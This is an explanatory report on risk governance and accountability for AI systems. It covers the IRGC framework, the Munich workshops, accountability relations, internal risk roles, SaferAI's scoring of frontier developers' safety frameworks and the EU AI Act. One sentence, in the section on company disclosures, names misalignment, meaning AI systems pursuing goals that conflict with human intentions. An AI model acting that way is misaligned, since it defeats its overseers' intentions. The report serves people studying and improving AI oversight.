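# Risk governance frameworks for AI: how risk information is collected, analysed, communicated and acted on, and what such frameworks must achieve

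## What risk governance is and where the five requirements come from

Risk governance is the set of people, rules and procedures through which a society or an organisation gathers information about a risk, analyses it, communicates it and decides what to do. It includes both public authorities and private companies, and it matters most where no single authority can make a binding decision and several parties have to coordinate. This is often the case with AI systems. One company builds a model, another deploys it, a regulator may supervise either company, and a person harmed by a wrong output may never have dealt with any of them.

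The concept of risk governance comes from the study of older dangers such as chemicals, nuclear power and contaminated food. In 2005 the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation that advises policymakers and risk managers, published an influential framework for it. The sociologist Ortwin Renn led the work. *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008) reprints the 2005 text, and IRGC (2017) condenses and updates it.

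In 2022, researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) asked whether risk governance could help determine who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. They used two workshops with practitioners to derive five requirements for AI risk frameworks: balance between general and specialised rules, extendability, representation of the people concerned, transparency, and a long-term orientation.

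### Risk, hazard, management and governance

IRGC defines risk as uncertainty about the consequences of an activity or event for something people value, together with the severity of those consequences. The uncertainty may be about what will happen, how likely or how bad it is, or when and where. A hazard is a source of possible harm. In Renn's example, a pathogen remains just as dangerous in itself after people are immunised, but those who can resist it face little risk.

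The same difference applies to AI. In an invented example, a bank uses a model to score 10,000 loan applications a month, 8,000 of them from people who would repay. The hazard is a faulty model that scores some creditworthy people too low. The size of the risk depends on further facts: how many such people apply, whether a refusal shuts them out of credit or only sends them to another lender, and how sure anyone can be about either. The sizes of the groups affected matter too. Suppose 7,000 of the creditworthy applicants belong to a larger group and 1,000 to a smaller one. If wrongful refusals rose by 8 percentage points in the smaller group alone, 80 more creditworthy people would be refused a loan each month, but the rate across all creditworthy applicants would rise by only 1 percentage point.

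Risk management means choosing and carrying out measures against a risk. The bank might retrain the model, send borderline cases to a loan officer or drop the model. Risk governance also covers who decided that unequal refusals count as a risk, who measured them, whether rejected applicants had any say, and who can hold the bank accountable afterwards.

Writers on AI often reverse this relationship and treat risk governance as part of risk management. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists it as one of four components of risk management, alongside identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, and mitigating them. In the report's usage, risk governance connects decisions about risk to an organisation's strategy, through such means as incident reports, a clear division of responsibilities and protection for whistleblowers. That narrower meaning suits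 a company that is improving its own internal practices. The wider one works better for questions of accountability, because the people to whom the company owes an explanation are often outside it.

### The Council's framework, phase by phase

The framework has four phases, plus work that continues throughout. IRGC groups the phases around two activities, understanding a risk and deciding what to do about it, and recommends that different people take responsibility for each. In the bank, someone outside the department that wants to launch the model would estimate its errors. The two sides still work together to frame the problem at the start and to judge the findings. Renn concedes that the separation is less clear in practice, since managers sometimes have to act before anyone has assessed the risk.

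**Pre-assessment.** This phase draws on early signals of trouble, the views of the parties involved, and existing laws and scientific conventions. Renn divides the work into framing the problem, watching for early warnings, screening, and settling the conventions for the later analysis. The parties first disagree over framing. For example, consumers may see every artificial food additive as a risk, while the food industry worries about pathogens that multiply because people store food badly at home. Screening assigns each risk to a suitable procedure, so that familiar risks do not go through the full process and emergencies do not wait for it. The conventions include what counts as an adverse effect and how to combine different harms on one scale. Renn considers these judgements unavoidable and does not think they discredit the results, but he thinks managers and interested parties need to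 know about them.

This phase produces a description of the problem, including its boundaries in scope and time, and a plan for studying it. At this point, someone at the bank decides whether a wrongful refusal is a harm to the applicant or merely lost business, and which groups to compare. If nobody thinks of the smaller group then, the later calculations will probably leave it out.

**Appraisal** starts from the description of the problem and produces knowledge about it through a risk assessment and a concern assessment. The risk assessment is the technical part. Analysts identify the hazard and the strength of the link between cause and effect, then establish who or what is exposed and how vulnerable they are, and combine the results into an estimate. Ideally the estimate is a probability distribution over the possible consequences, but where the data are too thin, it is a description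 in words. The concern assessment is a systematic study of what different groups fear, value and expect.

IRGC uses North Sea herring to illustrate this combination. The fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators had ignored signs of low stocks. When the signs returned in 1995, the authorities drew on scientific knowledge of the stock and the concerns of fishermen and the industry, involved fishermen and the industry in the decision, and quickly imposed quotas. By 2003 the stock had recovered without even a temporary closure. The case fits the argument, though the quick response and the memory of the earlier collapse may have mattered as much as the attention to people's concerns.

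**Characterisation and evaluation.** The people who must judge the estimate and the record of concerns first characterise the state of knowledge as simple, complex, uncertain, ambiguous or a mixture of these. A risk is complex when its causes are hard to trace and measure, and uncertain when the data are missing or poor. It is ambiguous when people accept the same findings but disagree about what they mean or what is tolerable. The bank may well face both complexity and ambiguity. Many variables in a loan file correlate with group membership, so the cause of a gap in refusals between groups is hard to isolate. People who agree on the size of the gap can also disagree about whether it is unfair.

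IRGC uses the label to decide whom to involve. Regulators and industry experts can handle a simple risk by routine. A complex risk also calls for outside scientists, an uncertain one for the people affected, and an ambiguous one for a debate that includes civil society. Evaluators then weigh the findings against social values, economic interests and political considerations, and judge whether the risk is acceptable as it stands, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable.

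**Management.** In the last phase, managers use that judgement to draw up options for avoiding, reducing, transferring or retaining the risk. They compare the options against criteria set beforehand, then implement their choice. The state of knowledge matters here as well. Routine regulation is enough for simple risks, but complex ones need expert models and safeguards with some margin. Under uncertainty, managers are advised to avoid irreversible decisions and prepare for surprises, and under ambiguity, to bring the opposing groups into discussion. The phase produces measures and the results of monitoring them, which go back to the people who made the original assessment. Common failures listed by IRGC include risks for which no entity is legally responsible, decision-makers who never feel the effects of their decisions, and decisions that nobody revisits when new knowledge arrives.

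Communication, stakeholder engagement and attention to context accompany every phase. In many older procedures, communication meant explaining a decision after it was made. IRGC wants assessors and managers to exchange information with each other and with the public from the beginning. The framework's list of failures also includes too much engagement, or "paralysis by analysis", in which so many parties take part that no decision follows. Context means the skills and resources of the institutions involved, the trust they enjoy and the regulatory habits of the country. Differences in context alone may cause a procedure that works in one place to fail in another.

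IRGC also applied the whole sequence to automated cars. Pre-assessment maps the issues, the parties and their interests. Risk assessment covers crashes, cybersecurity, privacy and legal exposure, and the concern assessment draws on surveys in which most people favoured the technology but some did not want to use it themselves. The main question in the evaluation is when such cars are safe enough for public roads. Management covers traffic rules, vehicle standards, certification and liability law. The case dates from 2017, before most of those measures were in place, so it shows how to organise the questions but cannot show that the method leads to better decisions. The framework's list of users, which includes the US Department of Homeland Security and a European food-safety project, is evidence of uptake, not of better decisions.

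### Two workshops on AI and accountability

In *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, Hohma, Boch and colleagues (2023) examined why these ideas had made so little progress in AI. Accountability is an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. They saw a practical link to risk governance, because holding someone to account for a harm requires knowing who was supposed to deal with the risk, by what means and on what information. A working system of risk governance would already have settled these questions. Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, funded the study together with the university's ethics institute, helped set the study's goal and took part in the workshops.

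The first workshop had 18 participants, including three organisers. Eight worked in academia and ten in the private sector, with backgrounds from engineering to law. They began with an open discussion of the most pressing problems of AI risk and accountability. The design problems they raised were biased data, privacy, safety, and the gap between what developers can explain and what they need to explain. They also raised problems with how systems are used, such as public trust, education and the lack of detailed law.

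Small groups then worked on three cases, which TUM's *Accountability Requirements for AI Applications* (2022) describes. A carmaker considers a faster driving style for its self-driving cars because customers find them slow. A care home buys robots that help residents walk. A credit agency sells scores from a new AI model but does not disclose the model to the firms that buy the scores or to the people it rates.

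The credit case resembles the invented bank. Participants named bias by gender or social background, weak consent to the use of old data, and a shortage of mature methods for auditing algorithms. They also saw a danger in speed, since a fast model can affect many people before anyone has time to intervene. They held the agency, the regulator and the data broker responsible for biased data. Across all three cases, they assigned nearly every risk to the company that provides the system, and named regulators next most often. But Hohma and colleagues observe that nobody discussed who inside the company should be responsible for what.

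The second workshop addressed that omission. It had 19 people, again including three organisers, with the other 16 from industry. Some had attended the first workshop. The organisers polled the 16 participants. Thirteen said they encountered AI risks in their daily work, one said no and two did not vote. Only two said they used any method or technical tool to handle those risks, while eleven said no and three did not vote.

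Participants then split into two groups to design a process of their own. One group chose unfair treatment of particular groups as its risk, the other unanticipated effects on people. Each sketched a proactive process, to prevent the harm, and a reactive one, to respond once it had happened. Hohma and colleagues found essentially the same four steps in all of the sketches:

1. Analyse the problem: define it, identify and assess the risk, and set targets.
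2. Plan the response, including ways to reduce the harm.
3. Carry out the plan.
4. Test the outcome with users and feed the results back.

The steps resemble those of established standards such as ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, and the authors conclude that existing ideas carry over to AI. Both groups filled in a canvas that the organisers had supplied, which weakens the support their agreement provides. Unlike the Council's framework, the sketch moves straight from analysis to response, without a separate step for judging whether the risk is tolerable at all.

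The proactive and reactive processes differed more in who was responsible for each step than in the steps themselves. In the proactive processes, participants assigned the first two steps mainly to management and the last two to development teams. In the reactive processes, they spread responsibility across all teams throughout. That may be realistic for an emergency, but it makes it hard to say afterwards who was in charge. Participants saw a role for outside actors, both public and private, at every step.

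### From complaints to requirements

Before the design exercise, the organisers had asked participants what worked in current methods, what did not, what made daily work difficult and what a good tool would need. Participants praised the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and some technical tools for detecting bias, but they had more complaints than praise. Their main complaint was that nobody had defined or distributed accountability. They had no process to follow and no plan for putting things right. Smaller companies lacked the money to develop their own methods, and many firms misjudged the urgency. Opaque models made risks hard to find and hard to treat. Hohma and colleagues turned these answers into five requirements.

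| Requirement | The complaint behind it | What a framework should offer |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Procedures do not fit the organisation's own context, yet many frameworks are too narrow to give a uniform procedure | A common, standardised base with additions for each sector |
| Extendability | Methods cope badly with unforeseen events and "unknown unknowns" | Room for new risks, technologies and laws as they appear |
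| Representation | Tools cover only some risks, neglect effects on people and leave out public opinion | Input from experts in the field and from the wider population |
| Transparency | Methods are unclear, and so are the duties within them | Procedures that experts and non-experts can understand and use |
| Long-term orientation | Many methods take no long view | Continuous monitoring and updating |

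The five requirements are inferences from what participants said, and topics that came up more often were treated as more urgent. Participants did not vote on the list, and the study did not test a method built to the five requirements in any organisation. Unclear accountability was the leading complaint, but clear accountability is not one of the five. According to the paper, transparency should help reveal who is responsible. The demand for clear accountability frameworks appears in a separate list of six calls to regulators and companies, alongside a standard definition of risk and better evaluation of effects on people. The five requirements therefore describe the qualities of a good method, and a company could satisfy all of them on paper and still have no one in charge of a given risk.

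Hohma and colleagues looked for an answer in the draft EU AI Act. The draft required providers of high-risk systems to keep an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of management and staff, but it did not specify what the framework must contain. The Act has since become law, although its duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 and August 2028.

### How well the findings have held up

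The study is weak evidence for claims about industry as a whole. The organisers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the participants were largely people who already cared about AI risks, and 13 out of 16 is a poor estimate of how many practitioners elsewhere notice them. The authors paraphrased the discussions from notes, without recordings, and describe their analysis as non-systematic and exploratory. The workshops took place in 2022, before general-purpose chatbots were widely used and before the main AI laws existed.

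The Munich study's size, at least, is normal for the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, and those that relied on workshops averaged 12 participants. The review, five of whose nine authors work at Microsoft Research, is the best available check on the Munich findings. It suggests that one finding is out of date. Practitioners have become more aware of AI risks, the work has become more professional, and companies have adopted more toolkits and guidelines, so a poll today would probably find more than two users in sixteen. The finding about the need for balance has held up better, since practitioners still lack tools that fit their application, industry and stage of development. Training remains limited, and support from employers is uneven.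 The evidence is also uneven by region, as 130 of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included participants from Asia.

The complaint about accountability has also recurred. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study with industry professionals, describes fragmented accountability and unclear ownership of AI governance. Many companies dealt with risks only after a problem arose, and they relied on supplier assurances that were often unverified. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners about the EU AI Act. They rated the law as highly important, but most of their organisations were still in early preparation, worked mainly by hand from checklists, and seldom had fully implemented and continuously monitored policies. Both studies are also small, but they are useful because separate groups of people agree, some of them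 asked four years after the Munich workshops.

On representation, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) reports that many AI auditing tools show no obvious sign that their makers consulted practitioners or the people affected. It also notes a lack of empirically proven methods and calls for frameworks that are both broad and flexible, which is close to what the Munich paper means by balance and extendability.

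The larger change since 2022 is that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, now publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes these as corporate policies that set out how a company manages risk and justify how it keeps risk at an acceptable level. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They also describe new public instruments, including an EU code of practice for general-purpose models and a second version of China's AI safety governance framework. The workshop complaint that there was "no process to follow" therefore applies less than it did, at least to these companies.

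Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that the new processes reduce risk in practice, partly because few incidents are publicly recorded and no standardised external audit exists. Developers were also slow to learn that established risk management methods carry over to AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) observes that their early policies generally made no reference to the literature on risk management, and that they lacked a well-defined risk tolerance and a systematic way of identifying risks.

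Outside this small group, there is often no public evidence of any process. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for statements that recognise any of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, and the estimate for the 1,000 largest is 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Developers of general-purpose AI were more forthcoming, but while 85% acknowledged discrimination, only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk it never mentions in public. Regulators and researchers usually cannot see inside the company to check.

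## Accountability: who answers for which risk, and to whom

Participants in the Munich workshops complained above all that nobody had defined or distributed accountability. Fixing this requires naming a person responsible for each risk, giving someone the power to question that person, and ensuring that the answers have consequences.

### Accountability as a relation

Much of the research follows Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who in 2007 defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can question and judge the actor. Maranke Wieringa adapted the definition to algorithms in 2020.

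Their account has five parts, which the invented bank can illustrate. The actor is whoever owes the explanation, such as the bank or the manager who put its credit model into use. The forum is whoever may demand it, which could be a rejected applicant, a regulator, a court or the bank's own board. The relation between the two determines how much the forum can obtain. A regulator can require documents, for example, while an applicant may only be able to ask for reasons. The criteria are the standards for judging the conduct, such as the law against discrimination. The consequences range from a corrected decision to a fine. Wieringa adds that an AI system usually has several actors, each answering for their own design, decision or use, and that a forum may ask about one component or the whole system.

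*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 67 articles from several disciplines and describes accountability as a process in which an actor gives information, a forum discusses it, and consequences follow if the forum finds fault. The paper distinguishes accountability from transparency. A bank that publishes its model lets outsiders see how it works, but somebody still has to explain why it works that way and who decided that it should.

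*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) sets out three conditions for an accountability relation between an actor and the forum it answers to. The actor has to recognise the forum's authority, since otherwise its reports are voluntary. The forum has to be able to interrogate the actor, so nobody can be accountable only to themselves. The forum's supervision also has to limit what the actor can do with the powers it has been given. An AI company that publishes a safety policy by choice and can rewrite it at will meets these conditions poorly, however detailed the policy is.

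Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals. Compliance means the bank meets certain standards. Reporting means it keeps the records needed to explain a refusal. Oversight means someone examines those records and judges the bank's conduct, and enforcement attaches consequences to that judgement. An arrangement can serve some of these goals without the others, as when an ombudsman may investigate and recommend but has no power to punish. Novelli and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which goals come first. Standards and preliminary checks matter most before anything has gone wrong, and explanations and sanctions afterwards.

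### Whether assigned duties close responsibility gaps

Critics of AI often warn of a responsibility gap, in which a system does harm and no one seems to be the right person to blame. One cause is that a model learns its behaviour from data, so its developers may be unable to foresee a particular output. People normally blame each other only for what they could foresee and control.

The other cause is organisational. So many people contribute to an AI system that no single contribution explains the result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. As Novelli and colleagues observe, a discriminatory output may come from biased data, a bug, a programmer's error, misuse, existing discrimination that the model has copied, or a combination of these. People who share responsibility this widely may each feel no obligation to prevent the harm. Too many forums can also be a problem,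 because if a regulator, an auditor and a court all apply different criteria, procedures multiply without protecting anyone better.

When duties are assigned in advance, the forum can ask questions that have answers even if the model is opaque. Suppose the bank's model begins to refuse 80 more creditworthy applicants from the smaller group each month. Perhaps nobody intended this or can say which variable caused it. But if the head of consumer lending had the duty to watch for unequal refusals, the forum can ask whether they compared the groups, when they noticed the gap and what they did next.

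This establishes who must answer for the harm, but not whether anyone is to blame. Novelli and colleagues point out that a person or company can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability, where the law requires compensation regardless of fault. If the head of lending did everything the role required and harm still occurred, there may be nobody to blame. The applicants would still need corrected decisions and perhaps compensation, which the companies involved could fund through shared liability or insurance.

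Assigned duties also fail under ordinary conditions. A risk that nobody has identified has no owner. An owner without the authority or budget to change the model can only take the blame for the risk. If the owner answers only to a superior who wants the model launched, that superior may never ask how the risk was handled.

### Roles inside an organisation

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written mostly by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, borrows roles from banking, aviation and other industries with long experience of managing risk, and groups them into six categories.

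| Category | Roles and practices | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Risk owners, a senior risk committee, rules for go/no-go decisions, a route for urgent cases | The head of consumer lending owns the risk of unequal refusals; the committee decides whether the model may launch |
| Advice and challenge | A chief risk officer and a central risk team | The risk team estimates the model's errors for each group and can object to the launch |
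| Culture | Leaders' example, everyday awareness of risk, safe ways to speak up | A loan officer can report strange refusals anonymously |
| Oversight | The board, usually through a risk or audit committee | Directors question both the head of lending and the chief risk officer |
| Audit | Internal auditors and outside specialists | Auditors check whether the comparison of groups took place and was sound |
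| Transparency | Disclosure of risks, governance structure and incidents | The bank reports its main risks publicly and serious errors to the regulator |

The table is based on a model that banks and other large firms call the three lines. The first line is the managers who take risks in the course of business and therefore own them. The second line is the specialists who advise and challenge those managers. Internal auditors form the third line and check the work of the other two. The board supervises all three lines, and outside auditors and regulators examine the organisation.

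The separation guards against conflicts of interest, as does IRGC's split between assessing and managing a risk. Without it, the head of lending's launch deadline would influence the estimate of the model's errors. The chief risk officer is therefore accountable for the process of managing risk but owns none of the risks. Internal auditors report to a committee of the board, so that the managers they examine cannot easily suppress the findings. Culture matters because staff several levels down usually see trouble first, but every level of management has an incentive to pass on good news, so senior managers may hear only a fraction of what they need to know.

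A risk register connects the roles. Its entry for unequal refusals would name the risk's owner, give the level of risk before and after safeguards, list the indicators staff watch, and set out planned actions with deadlines and resources. When the 80 additional refusals appear, the risk team records the gap and alerts the head of lending, who proposes a remedy. The committee decides whether to suspend the model or send borderline cases to loan officers. The board receives a report, and auditors later check whether each step happened on time. An outsider investigating the harm could then see which step failed.

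The case for this structure in AI rests mainly on analogy. Its record in banking is mixed, since banks with risk officers and audit committees still failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Separate roles make it possible to challenge a decision, but the people in them need enough knowledge and independence to do so.

### How twelve AI companies describe these roles

SaferAI has since used its own framework to grade 12 companies that published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, reports the results. The researchers scored each company's framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the text did not mention a subject to 100% for exemplary treatment, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. They weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing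 and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A statement that a company "may" do something earned less than a firm commitment.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision for every criterion would score 54%. In risk governance, the median was 20% and Anthropic scored highest at 49%, but combining the best provisions would give a score of 75%, more than in any other area. The researchers suggest that AI companies could copy mature governance practices from other industries but mostly have not, whereas good methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet.

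The scores for individual roles show where the gaps are.

| Role or practice | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% |
| Named risk owners | 75% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Management risk committee | 90% (G42) | The median was 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight scored 0% |
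| Challenge to management | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |
| Board risk committee | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Public disclosure of risks | 75% (four companies) | Five scored 50% |

Most companies explain how they decide whether to release a model, but few say who inside the company can contest the decision. OpenAI goes further than most. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, a board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. However, OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without involving the advisory group.

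The study assesses companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also wrote the standard, did the scoring and helped G42 draft its framework, which earned the top mark for its risk committee. Companies with less capable models may also find ambitious promises easier to make. Rankings depend heavily on what the assessors count. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives them 5% and 20%. The finding that challenge and audit are weak is more reliable than the ranking, because the weakness appears in most of the 12 companies.

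### What has changed since the scoring

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and the scores reflect the changes. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that might review its decisions. The revision replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell which body to question. xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may" and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company gave a clear justification for its changes.

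Anthropic's framework has changed the most since the scoring. SaferAI assessed version 2.2, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with a complete rewrite in February 2026. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current. The rewrite ended the company's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) justifies this change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world might end up less safe.

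*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. But it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to approve each risk report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews of risk reports.

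Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the weak point when the policy is compared with the three lines model. SaferAI could not tell from version 2.2 of the policy whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. In version 3.4, the same person approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy and oversees its implementation. The officer therefore has to challenge decisions that they also help to make. The main check on the officer comes from the board and the Trust, which usually hear about decisions after they are made.

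Laws have begun to penalise developers for violating their own frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, although SaferAI's researchers note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law provides the outside enforcement that a voluntary policy lacks. It may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a regulator can enforce little against a company that says only that it "may" pause.

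### Written roles and daily practice

Even precise documents may have little influence on how people work. For *Improvising Accountability*, Gagua (2025) spent a year and a half inside a Dutch regulatory agency that was building AI systems to decide where to send inspectors. She interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers, sat in on five meetings and read internal documents. She followed one system the agency had built earlier and another still in development.

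Staff were often unsure who owned the data, the model's outputs or the paperwork. One manager recalled that their team had left the risk documentation to the legal department, which assumed the team was doing it. Gagua calls this "responsibility without mandate". People felt obliged to act but had no formal authority, so they decided case by case what to disclose and who should answer for it. One team built a tool to explain the model's outputs but found that most users did not understand the explanations. Others wrote their own guidelines and revised them as they went.

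Gagua sees this improvisation as a sign of resilience and doubts that more formal procedures are always the answer. She has a point about problems that a rule written in advance would not have fitted, such as the explanation tool. But one line in a register would have settled who was to write the missing risk documentation. Improvised arrangements also disappear when the people who made them leave, so an inspected business that complains later may find nobody who can explain the decision. The findings are preliminary and come from a single agency. However, that agency is a regulator in a country with a strong reputation for responsible AI, so the confusion is probably not limited to careless organisations.

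### When several organisations share a system

The same confusion can arise between companies, where no common superior can settle it. Suppose the bank bought its credit model from a software company, which had trained it on records from a data broker. The broker answers to the software company for the records, the software company answers to the bank for the model, and the bank answers to the applicant for the decision. If nobody tested the model on the smaller group, the software company can say it did not know who the bank's applicants were, and the bank can say it relied on the software company's tests.

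A contract can prevent much of this dispute by stating who compares the groups and on whose data, what the supplier must disclose when a gap appears, and who can withdraw the model. The bank still has to explain its decision to the applicant, who has never dealt with the other two companies. Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that a public body likewise cannot pass its responsibility to a vendor. Xavier recommends that public bodies map the roles of developers, integrators, deployers, security teams, legal overseers and auditors, though nobody has yet tested the proposed framework in practice.

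The EU AI Act divides duties in a similar way. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the developer, to run a quality management system that covers design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The accountability framework that Hohma and colleagues noticed in the draft Act is part of this system and must cover all of these tasks. The Act counts the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

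Article 17 would have helped at the Dutch agency, where risk documentation went unwritten, because it requires someone to be responsible for every listed task. It does not require a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or any separation between the people who build a system and those who judge its risks. A provider could apparently comply with a chart that assigns every task to the product team. Novelli and colleagues, writing about the draft, read the article as a form of accountability that works mainly by placing duties on providers before anything goes wrong.

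In the example, Article 17 applies to the software company. It would apply to the bank only if the bank became the provider, such as by building the model itself or selling it under its own name. The bank could then meet most of the article's requirements by following the governance rules for financial institutions, which already require independent risk management. As a deployer, the bank has other duties under the Act, including monitoring the system and assigning human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A loan officer who can review the model's refusals but not overturn them would lack the necessary authority.

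## Collecting risk information before a system is used

Before a system goes into use, its developer and deployer have to find out what could go wrong and write it down in a form others can act on. They usually start by listing the AI systems, then set the scope of the inquiry, search for hazards, gather evidence about them, and record the results and any remaining unknowns in the risk register.

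### Listing systems and setting boundaries

People responsible for a product do not always know that it contains AI, so they may not look for the hazards AI introduces. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) describes a car braking system with around 20 sensors, each of which used machine learning. The safety engineers who had to approve the system told a security expert, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle."

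An inventory guards against this. It records each system's version, supplier, purpose and data, the decisions that depend on its output, and the manager responsible for it. The bank's inventory should include the credit model and, less obviously, the tool that reads applicants' income from scanned payslips, because its mistakes would distort the credit score. Suppliers also add AI features through routine updates, so the bank has to ask them about changes and redo the inventory. Even then, it will miss chatbots that staff use without telling anyone.

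The next step is to decide which use of the system to examine. Medical device regulation offers a precedent. In the UK, a manufacturer has to state a device's intended use, and the device's risk class depends on that statement. One participant in the study by Crabtree and colleagues described a small company that wanted to sell software for analysing images from other manufacturers' cameras. The company had tested the software with only one camera model, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted its sale only for use with that model.

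The bank might limit its inquiry to consumer loans, from the payslip to the final decision, including any review by a loan officer. If it later wanted to use the model for mortgages, it would need new evidence.

### Risk taxonomies and attempts to connect them

The quickest way to start looking for hazards is with a risk taxonomy, an organised list of risks that others have already identified. The largest is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compile from published frameworks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes an earlier version with 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the fourth version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to over 1,700 risks. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites the MIT researchers'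 finding that at least 74 frameworks for AI risk exist.

The repository classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after deployment. It also sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which can serve as a checklist. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) used the subdomains to identify which risks OpenAI had chosen to evaluate. The bank would think of discrimination without the checklist, but the domain on human-computer interaction might prompt it to ask a less obvious question, such as whether loan officers will trust a low score too readily.

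Combining many frameworks captures risks that a single one would miss. In 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes its own taxonomy, points out that the repository's total overstates the variety of risks because it lists equivalent risks from different frameworks separately. It also objects that the repository does not help users measure the risks it lists. AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risk types, does include a set of safety tests.

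Taxonomies also divide AI risks in different ways. The EU AI Act sorts applications by level of risk, while China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 separates risks within the technology from risks in its application and risks that follow from its wider use (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*). Lists of risks differ even for a single use of AI. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) compares three industry studies of generative AI in software development. Six risks, including data leaks and copyright infringement, appeared in all three. Only one study listed false output and unsuitable data, and only one listed environmental impact.

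Several groups are trying to connect the lists, so that an organisation that has worked through one can see what another would add. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, which stores several taxonomies in a common format, records how risks in one relate to risks in another, and lets users add their own. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University have linked more than 1,000 governance documents to categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring catalogued risks, documented incidents and governance documents together.

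*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) examines mappings between the EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Most mappings match individual controls, but the three documents differ in their legal force, who they apply to and what they treat as a risk. A company could therefore match every control in the standard to an article of the Act and wrongly conclude that it had complied with the law. To avoid this, the paper's own mapping keeps a separate judgement of risk under each document.

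Some tools now automate part of the search for risks. In the system that Tirupathi and colleagues built, a language model answers a questionnaire about the intended use and proposes risks, and the user corrects the results. This saves time, but it still largely finds risks that somebody has already catalogued. A taxonomy also cannot show how likely a risk is in a particular organisation, or which hazards arise from the way its staff work.

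### What practitioners know

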